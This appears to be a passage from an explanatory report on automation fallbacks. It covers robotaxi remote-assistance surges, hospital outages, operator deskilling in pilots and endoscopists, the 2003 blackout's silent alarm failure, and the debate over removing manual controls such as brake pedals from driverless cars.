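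The easiest way to shorten the queue is to have the cars send fewer questions to human assistants, but this also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced for safety. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often assistants used to correct the software at dark signals, which Waymo has not published.

The new blackout settings also address only one cause of a surge. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, and others blocked nearby streets. This time the problem was crowds and heavy traffic.

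### Hospitals without their computers

Hospitals can't stop work as easily as an airline or a taxi company can. Their computers carry doctors' orders to the pharmacy and laboratory, return test results and warn of dangerous drug combinations. Many also let one nurse watch the heart rhythms of patients in several rooms. When these systems fail, staff write orders on paper, carry them by hand and telephone the results. Each task takes longer, but the number of patients stays the same. Without the central monitor, someone also has to walk from bed to bed to check on them.

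*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) examines the effects of ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It matches the attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and compares changes at attacked hospitals with changes at others. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25%. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The paper estimates that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the period.

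Studying patients already in hospital was sensible because ambulances may take the sickest people elsewhere after an attack, which could make a comparison of new patients misleading. These patients were also in much the same position as the aircraft already flying towards the UK, because a hospital can turn away new arrivals more easily than it can move the people in its beds. The study's main limits are that it covers mostly older people and that insurance claims do not show which missing system contributed to a death, or whether staff were too slow or lacked information. The estimate also rests on a small number of deaths.

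An outage can also hit many hospitals at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) scanned hospital services visible from the internet to see which had stopped responding, and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. More than 200 of the services that failed were directly involved in patient care, such as those giving access to health records and medical images. Most of the disrupted services returned within six hours.

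This study measured computers, not patients, so it cannot show whether anyone was harmed. Scans from outside also miss equipment on a hospital's internal network. The researchers did not confirm the cause with each hospital, and a separate Microsoft cloud outage at about the same time may explain some of the disruptions. CrowdStrike rejected the findings for such reasons. Even if the true share was well below a third, the outage exposed a weakness in hospitals' usual plan of sending ambulances to neighbouring hospitals when one is attacked. That helps much less if the neighbours have lost their computers too.

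### Shedding load early

Reducing the number of incoming tasks is the quickest remedy, and it works best before a backlog forms. Each hour of delay adds another *a* − *m* tasks, the difference between hourly arrivals and what staff can handle in an hour. If an operator cuts arrivals to exactly what staff can handle, the backlog stops growing, but the operator has to cut further to clear it.

Paused work also needs a safe place to wait. An aircraft can stay at its gate, but a robotaxi has to find a place to park or drive back to a depot, possibly through more dark intersections. Suspending new rides therefore does not end the requests for help. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves.

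Operators may hesitate to warn of a possible problem because false alarms are disruptive. NATS worried that early warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. Most airlines and airports disagreed, and told the panel they would rather be warned, even if NATS then solved the problem quickly. Some airports had learned of the failure from the news. The panel recommended earlier notice and regular updates, which are far less disruptive than a flight restriction and let airlines prepare for one.

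Waymo acted earlier in a storm on 18 November 2026. It said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The smaller fleet probably meant fewer stuck cars, but nobody can tell how many fewer. A substation fire would also come without a forecast to act on.

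### Keeping reserve staff

NATS calculated that processing flight plans by hand at 80% of the computer's rate would take about 200 more people, working shifts around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million annually. If a failure costs £75 million to £100 million, the extra staff would pay for themselves by preventing one every seven to nine years.

That comparison overstates the value of reserve staff because they would not prevent the whole loss. NATS also expected so much manual entry to introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The staff would protect against the failure of only one of the company's roughly 270 systems. The panel agreed that a full manual reserve was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

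The panel was more sympathetic to keeping engineers in reserve. Having a system specialist on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, so the panel suggested doing this only in summer and at other busy times. These engineers could repair several systems, while extra data-entry staff could do the work of only one. When people are more than ten times slower than the computer, spending money on faster repairs will often help more than spending it on extra staff.

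Hospitals and robotaxi companies have a stronger case for reserve staff. Extra nurses and clerks are useful in any outage and in many other emergencies. Remote assistants can answer questions about floods and crowds as well as dark traffic signals. Waymo says it can add more assistants as demand rises, but less than an hour passed between the surge and the suspension during the blackout, so a reserve that took an hour to assemble would have arrived too late.

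### Limiting how fast reliance grows

An organisation can also keep its load within what the fallback can handle. If an outage lasts *T* hours and tasks can safely wait *w* hours, the largest load that never causes a harmful delay is:

*a* = *m*(1 + *w*/*T*)

With 60 plans an hour processed manually, two hours of useful stored data and a six-hour repair, the limit is 80 plans an hour, about a tenth of the UK's air traffic in a busy hour. No government would accept that limit on air travel. Once people rely on a service this heavily, the practical options are better backups and faster repairs.

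Regulators can raise the question earlier, when a company wants to install or change a system. The UK regulator had not audited the changes to the flight-plan software because it thought, correctly, that a failure was unlikely to affect safety. The panel recommended that, when choosing which systems to audit, the regulator also give enough weight to how much traffic the fallback could handle.

Robotaxi fleets are still small enough to limit. After the fireworks, Lurie asked California to make companies prove they can cope with major events before deploying their cars. Waymo had told the state regulator in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules.

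If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, slowing their growth would mean more crashes. Waymo claims 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in San Francisco, KQED reports. A fixed cap on fleet size would give up some of that benefit even if the company improved its fallback. A limit tied to the fallback's measured capacity would be fairer. Before adding cars, a company could run a drill in which a large part of its fleet sends help requests within a few minutes, and show how long the last car waits.

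## When operators lose the skill or the information to take over

Extra staff help in an outage only if they can do the work by hand and know that the computer has stopped doing it. Automation tends to weaken both abilities. People get worse at tasks they rarely perform, and those who monitor a process only through a computer may not notice when the display is out of date.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

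The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the work they can specify in advance, which is mostly routine.
2. People keep the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
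3. Because they no longer do the routine work, they lose the practice that kept them good at controlling the process.
4. They take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. At that moment they need more skill than usual, but they probably have less.

The skills operators lose include manual control, the ability to make the right adjustment at the right time. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

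Operators need to know how the process behaves to diagnose a fault and devise a response. They acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they forget what they seldom use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Even a perfectly trained operator may not know the system's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to replace the automation doesn't get that time.

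Operators cannot rely on constant watching for that knowledge. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working.

### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots are a good test of the argument because they learn to fly by hand and then spend much of their careers supervising automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

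The pilots' manual flying skills had held up fairly well. In one test they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the pilots ever practised flying this way.

Navigating without the flight computer went much worse. None of the pilots ever practised it, and only one made no errors. Nearly all of them could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon, so they had not forgotten the basic procedure. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misidentified the point for breaking off the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

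The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that normally identify such failures.

| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Consequence | Pilots who found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags behind the true altitude | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator is wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
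| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 triggered a stall warning | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the problem, but many kept following the faulty instrument. In the airspeed test, half of them triggered the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures. The crew of 737 MAX flight 302 had to sort out conflicting readings in a real emergency.

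About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). People may therefore keep their skills better if they follow what the automation is doing. Another possible explanation is that weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate.

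The study was small and tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how much anyone's skill had declined. The navigation tasks may also have been harder than the hand-flying tasks. But Casner and colleagues took as their starting point a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that tested pilots before and after a four-month break. Hand skills held up well in that experiment too, while memory for procedures and other thinking skills declined significantly.

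In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann found more erosion of hand skills than Casner and colleagues did. They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two results are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every deviation, including those too small to make a flight unsafe. Long-haul pilots also make fewer flights each month, so comparing them with short-haul pilots does not show how much of the loss is due to automation.

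### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The date determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

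In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

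A loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, so they could not check whether the doctors hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which can happen by chance if the earlier figures were unusually good.

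The doctors' detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, lower than before they had it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but a helpful tool should have raised the rate unless something else was lowering it. Deskilling, a heavier workload or a change in patients could have done so.

Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the passage of time is unlikely to explain the result, because the skills of such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes a real loss of skill less likely. It seems more plausible that doctors who had become used to markers on the screen searched less carefully without them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine and treats this study as an early signal.

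A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
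|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate was significantly different after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, so the Norwegian result makes a drop of that size unlikely among these doctors but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The less experienced doctors had over a year to improve between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

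The trial used different software and a different measure of detection, so it was not a true replication. It also tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary effect would matter in an outage, because doctors would lose the AI while they were still used to having it.

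Two smaller pieces of evidence also point away from deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI in early training improved trainees' later performance, but the study included only six doctors. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told *Scientific American* that more research is needed and that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

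### The 2003 blackout: alarms that failed silently

Skilled operators are of little use if they do not know they need to act. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). The task force's *August 14th Blackout*, the joint official investigation, describes what happened in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company.

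| Time | What happened | What the operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | They got no more alarms and no warning that the alarms had failed |
| 14:27 | A major line touched a tree, disconnected and reconnected | A neighbouring company, AEP, phoned about it, but they saw no alarm |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server failed, and its programs moved to a backup | Technical staff got an automatic page but did not tell them |
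| 14:54 | The backup failed too | Screens slowed down, and some paper charts drew flat lines |
| 15:05 | A second major line hit a tree and shut off | They did not notice |
| 15:08 | Technical staff restarted the main server, but the alarms stayed frozen | Nobody asked them whether the alarms were working |
| 15:32 | A third major line hit a tree and shut off | The regional grid coordinator phoned at 15:36 about an overload |
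| 15:41 | The line from 14:27 shut off for good | At 15:42, an operator told technical staff that something was "seriously sick" |

The backup server failed for much the same reason as the one at NATS. It inherited the problem that had disabled the main computer. The alarm program was still stalled when it transferred to the backup, and it brought the backup down 13 minutes later.

The rest of the control system was still collecting accurate readings and could still send commands. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the screens one by one, though slowly. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm that the line had disconnected, an operator replied that there had been no alarms and therefore no problem. A nuclear plant phoned three times about voltage swings.

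The operators had the authority to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. Investigators modelled what would have happened if they had cut 500 or 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. The investigators could not say whether this would have saved the line that was about to fail, but it would have prevented the later loss of another line, Sammis–Star. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability, looks for the causes of the blackout only in events before Sammis–Star failed. Cuts that large would have taken time because FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, so the operators needed the hour and a half they had lost.

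NERC also warned against blaming the alarm software or the trees instead of the people and organisations responsible for them. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, but the company had not set up a warning for such failures. If the technical staff had phoned the operators at 14:54, the operators would have known they had a problem 11 minutes before the first of the three lines shut off for good.

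### Independent instruments and alarms

Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" for rare events that people must notice quickly. The extra alarm has to test whether the first one works, not just whether its software is running. When FirstEnergy's technical staff restarted the server, their diagnostics showed that every program was running, although the alarm program was doing nothing useful. A better check would send a test alarm every minute and sound a separate buzzer if the test alarm didn't reach the operators' screens.

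Bainbridge also supported wiring the most important readings directly to displays and using software only for the details, so that operators could check the computer's picture against them. Danzig later made the same argument for analogue gauges. FirstEnergy had a few charts that did not depend on the failed servers and kept running all afternoon, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which revealed little about the lost lines. The control room had no map board, a wall diagram of the main lines and power plants, which might have shown the outages. Such a board would need its own connection to the equipment, or it could freeze along with the screens.

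### Scheduled practice and simulators

To maintain operators' manual skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process themselves for a short time on every shift. Some operators may welcome this. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the staff from switching the process to manual.

Some regulators already require recent practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the US rules. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take a test every year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules ensure that people do the job regularly, but a shift or flight may include little manual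 control.

Voluntary practice is harder to track. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

Simulators let people practise failures that would be too dangerous to create on a real system. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but Bainbridge thought teaching fast reactions required a realistic one. Designers cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general methods of diagnosis and include failures that trainees do not expect. Casner and colleagues' results support this, since the pilots who had rehearsed puzzling readings were no better at handling the unexpected failures.

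Casner and colleagues also suggest having pilots monitor the automation more actively, for example by checking each new course against a chart, but they doubt that people can keep this up with a system that seldom fails. Regular tests without the automation are probably more dependable than instructions to pay attention.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

Gan and Gan examine an organisation whose staff use an automated checker to help them review work such as software changes. A better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. They illustrate the consequences with a mathematical model, which produced the figures below, so these are not measurements.

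| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found with the checker | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over the long run, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses the fewest errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. Giving up practice can therefore be reasonable if errors during an outage are no worse than errors at other times, but not if a single missed error could be catastrophic or an attacker can wait for the outage.

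Retraining people after the checker fails may take too long. Suppose that staff need a level of skill *K* to meet the organisation's standard, that a fraction *q* of their skill survives each period, and that new training takes *L* periods to have any effect. With no other training already under way, the skill they need when the outage begins is:

starting skill = *K*/*q*^(*L* − 1)

If operators keep 90% of their skill each period and training takes four periods, they have to start with 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the minimum. This assumes that manual work during the outage restores no skill. If it restores some, they can start with less.

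Gan and Gan recommend measuring skill by planting known errors in work that staff have already verified, then having people check it without the automated tool. The test also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every error. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can detect a large shortfall in skill but not a small decline from one period to the next.

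An organisation can also make its reviewers more cautious during an outage. In the model, if reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the strongest checker catches 50.6% of flawed work at the start of an outage, up from 21.5%. However, the extra flags create more work when staff are already slower than usual.

### The cost of practising on live systems

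The main objection to scheduled manual work is that it exposes people to mistakes the automation would avoid. Beedle's example of filling a vessel by hand shows that frequent manual operation can cause more dangerous errors than automatic control. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots also missed more altitude and speed assignments when they flew the arrival by hand, although the differences could have been due to chance. It therefore makes sense to practise routine tasks on the live system in calm conditions and emergencies in the simulator.

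The risk to patients when doctors practise without AI also depends on the doctors' experience. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found a polyp in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it, so they might miss some patients' polyps if they turned it off for practice. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so their patients would probably lose little. These doctors are also the ones a hospital would most want to rely on in an outage.

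In some jobs, people can practise their skills with almost no added risk. A person reviewing computer code or an X-ray can record a judgement before seeing the software's answer, and then compare the two. This takes extra time, but the software still checks every case and the person gets immediate feedback. Pilots and plant operators cannot do this as easily, because their actions take effect at once.

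Practice is expensive even when it is safe. Gan and Gan estimate that requiring an organisation to find at least half of all errors during an outage would add about 15% to costs at the one with the strongest checker and nothing at the other two. Bainbridge called a similar result perhaps "the final irony": the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to step in, may need the most spending on training. A company that leaves out this expense overestimates its savings from automation.

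Training cannot help in every emergency. Bainbridge recommended an automatic shutdown when stopping a process is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, whatever it costs, because nobody could work out what was happening in time. Bainbridge concluded that designers should not build the process if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

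## The case for building without manual controls

Some engineers and regulators go further than Bainbridge. If people are out of practice and slow to take over, it may be safer to give them no controls at all. The strongest version of the argument has four premises:

1. People make mistakes more often than well-tested automation does.
2. When the automation fails, people usually take over too late to help.
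3. Someone can use a manual control by mistake or to cause harm on any day, not just during a failure.
4. Redundant equipment can cover the failures that the manual control was meant for.

If all four hold, a manual control may add more risk than it removes, and designers should leave it out.

### Testing the first three premises

The first premise is often true, as Beedle's figures for filling a vessel by hand and Waymo's claimed crash record suggest. But people need a fallback when the automation has already failed, and its average record doesn't help them then. A worker who gets a valve right nine times in ten is less reliable than a good controller but still much better than a failed one. The premise matters more when people can override working automation, because they will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

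A slow takeover matters more in some processes than in others. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A car at 100 km/h covers more than 700 metres in 26 seconds. A passenger who is asleep or has never learned to drive would do worse. Norsk Hydro's staff, by contrast, had time to reorganize whole plants around manual work.

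Good evidence supports the third premise. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that licensed drivers who pressed the wrong pedal caused about 16,000 crashes a year in the United States. Deliberate misuse is rarer but can be catastrophic. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Still, removing local controls to prevent sabotage could help a remote attacker, who does not have to visit each site.

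### When a manual control does more harm than good

Suppose that a manual control could help in *f* failures a year, that someone uses it successfully in a fraction *s* of them, and that each success averts harm *H*. People also misuse it *m* times a year, with average harm *D*. The control improves safety if:

*f* × *s* × *H* > *m* × *D*

Any accidents that the extra hardware causes by breaking down belong on the right-hand side too. The numbers below are invented.

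| | Handwheel on a cooling-water valve | Brake pedals in 2,500 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year in which it could help | 0.02 | 2 |
| Chance that someone uses it in time | 80% | 10% |
| Harm averted by each success | $5 million | 1 crash |
| **Harm averted per year** | **$80,000** | **0.2 crashes** |
| Mistaken or malicious uses per year | 0.05 | 182.5 |
| Average harm from each | $100,000 | 0.01 crashes |
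| **Harm caused per year** | **$5,000** | **1.8 crashes** |

The handwheel is clearly worth keeping, because few people go near it and those who do work at the plant. The pedals cause nine times as many crashes as they prevent, mainly because so many strangers ride within reach of them. The table is based on 20 rides per car per day, or 18.25 million a year across the fleet, with someone pressing the pedal needlessly on one ride in 100,000. If that happened on one ride in a million, the pedals would cause about as many crashes as they prevented.

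Designers can also reduce the harm from misuse without removing the control. On many trains, a passenger who pulls the emergency handle between stations alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform instead of stopping in a tunnel. This greatly reduces the harm from a prank, but it requires a driver.

### How airliners replaced cables with redundancy

Airliners are the best evidence for the fourth premise. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. The pilot moves a sidestick, computers work out how the control surfaces should move, and hydraulic actuators move them. Airbus kept two mechanical links as a last resort: a trim wheel for the horizontal stabilizer, and pedals that worked the rudder through cables. Both needed hydraulic pressure and gave only crude control, enough to hold the aircraft steady while the crew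 tried to restore the computers.

*AIRBUS A320/A330/A340 Electrical Flight Controls* (Brière and Traverse, 1993), written by two engineers who worked on the system, describes how five computers share control of pitch and roll. Two are of one type and three of another, and the two types have different processors and manufacturers. Each computer has two channels that run separately written programs. One channel issues commands and the other checks them. If the channels disagree for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. A fault in one type of processor or one program should therefore leave other computers working. The NATS backup lacked this protection because it ran the same software as the main computer.

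The power supplies are separate too. Each engine drives a generator, and a small auxiliary engine in the tail drives another. If all of them stop, a turbine drops into the airstream to supply emergency power, and batteries supply power until the turbine is running. Wires and hydraulic pipes follow different routes through the aircraft, so a fragment from a burst engine is unlikely to cut them all.

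Airbus later removed the mechanical links in stages:

| Aircraft | Entered service | Last-resort control |
|---|---|---|
| A320 | 1988 | Mechanical trim wheel and mechanical rudder |
| A340-600 | 2002 | Mechanical trim wheel; electrical rudder with its own backup module |
| A380 | 2007 | Electrical backup for pitch, roll and rudder |

If the A380's main flight-control computers all fail, a separate backup module reads its own sensors on the pilots' controls and moves a smaller set of control surfaces. If the normal electrical supply also fails, a small generator driven by hydraulic pressure powers the module.

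A software error cannot disable a cable, while an electrical backup is only as independent as its designers make it. But cables are heavy and can jam, and the A380 fleet, which uses electrical backup, had flown about 7.3 million hours without a fatal accident by the end of 2021. With 95% confidence, that record rules out a fatal accident rate above about one in 2.4 million hours. It is far too short to show that the design meets the rate of one in a billion hours that regulators expect for the loss of a critical system, so the case for the design also rests on analysis and testing of its parts.

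Redundant computers can also act together on bad data. In October 2008, a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas A330 sent false angle-of-attack readings, and the flight-control software twice pitched the aircraft down, injuring more than 100 people before the pilots landed safely. The computers were working, but their software did not filter out that pattern of errors.

That landing illustrates the main limit of the comparison, which is that Airbus replaced the cables but kept the pilots and their controls. The A380 is good evidence that manual control can work safely through well-separated electronics, but it provides little evidence about removing manual control altogether.

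### When the backup causes the accident

In February 2018, an A320 on a training flight in Tallinn stopped responding to both sidesticks in pitch just after take-off. It struck the runway, damaging its engines, and climbed again. The crew brought it back using engine thrust and the trim wheel, the aircraft's mechanical backup for pitch, and everyone on board survived. Estonian investigators criticized the instructor for continuing after repeated warnings, but they also traced the loss of control partly to a fault in the backup's own mechanism for overruling the electric trim.

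The political scientist Scott Sagan has studied this problem in nuclear weapons and security. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes how the US kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, in the 1960s. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or something had merely broken. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed near the base carrying four hydrogen bombs. None produced a nuclear explosion. Sagan argues that if one had, commanders might have lost the radar and the bomber at once and concluded that an attack had begun, which was the kind of false alarm the bomber was there to prevent.

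Sagan developed the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Backups add complexity, which creates new ways for one failure to spread. People may neglect a task because they assume someone else is covering it. Managers may also offset the extra safety by taking more risk, such as running a system faster. Adding guards at a nuclear site also adds people who could help a thief.

Aircraft engines illustrate the first point. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on one engine, that each engine fails with probability 0.01, and that 1 failure in 1,000 is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With *n* engines, the risk of losing the aircraft is roughly 0.01ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.001:

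| Engines | Approximate risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01001 |
| 2 | 0.00012 |
| 3 | 0.000031 |
| 4 | 0.000040 |

The third engine helps and the fourth makes things worse, because by then explosions account for nearly all the risk. The figures are invented.

Sagan's argument applies to a spare computer as much as to a handwheel, so it is a reason to check what each addition can break rather than to prefer automation over manual controls. A handwheel not connected to the software adds far fewer new interactions than a mechanism that lets a person and a computer overrule each other.

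### The brake-pedal proposal

FMVSS 135, the 1995 US standard for car brakes, requires a foot pedal. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA published a proposal to drop that requirement for vehicles that have no manual driving controls. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that a pedal could be a hazard if a passenger accidentally pressed it and overrode the automation.

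The proposal would keep the performance tests. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, a car without a pedal would still have to stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h. Onboard systems would have to apply the brakes without relying on an outside signal, and the brake warning light would have to be visible to every passenger. The parking brake would have to stay engaged by purely mechanical means, so that a power failure could not release it.

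These tests would show that the brakes work when the software applies them, but not that the software applies them at the right time. NHTSA is developing separate standards for that, and in July it announced a three-year, $5 million project with an industry group, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The gap matters because redundant brakes, motors and power supplies do not help if the software misinterprets its sensor data.

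In early December 2026 the proposal was not yet law and the existing standards still applied, although some outlets had reported it as a decision, including Claims Journal in *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA's own announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, describes only the start of a rulemaking. On 3 December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, expected final rules for vehicles without manual controls soon.

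### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In 2022 it certified that the car met the existing standards, but NHTSA disagreed. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox defended its reading of the rules but asked for permission to run a demonstration service, which it received that August.

A commercial exemption followed on 31 July 2026, covering parts of eight standards for two years and up to 2,500 vehicles a year. According to NHTSA (2026), the legal basis is that the standards would otherwise keep Zoox from selling or deploying a car at least as safe overall as one that complies. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox must tell the agency about crashes and inappropriate stops, and that NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems. Morrison said the car's equipment exceeded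 the equivalent requirements, but the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving worked properly.

Tesla certified its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, without seeking an exemption, as Zoox had first tried to do. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that if the certification stands, Tesla will avoid the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA opened an investigation of the certification in September, after Tesla began commercial service in Austin. Tesla's answer was due on 30 October, and IT之家 had found no further news by December. Meanwhile, Tesla extended the service to Dallas.

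### What takes the driver's place

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might stop in a parking space, at the side of the road or, at worst, in its current lane.

Remote staff then help the car move on. A regulator can ask a lot of them. NHTSA (2025) required Zoox's demonstration service to have a trained assistant who was attentive at all times and ready to make any car stop, stay stopped or pull over. Zoox could drive a car remotely only for short tasks such as recovering it. It also had to report every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds, and to tell NHTSA within five business days if a car had stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. Other companies set their own rules, and after an investigation Senator Markey (2026)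 wrote that their standards and qualifications for remote assistants varied widely.

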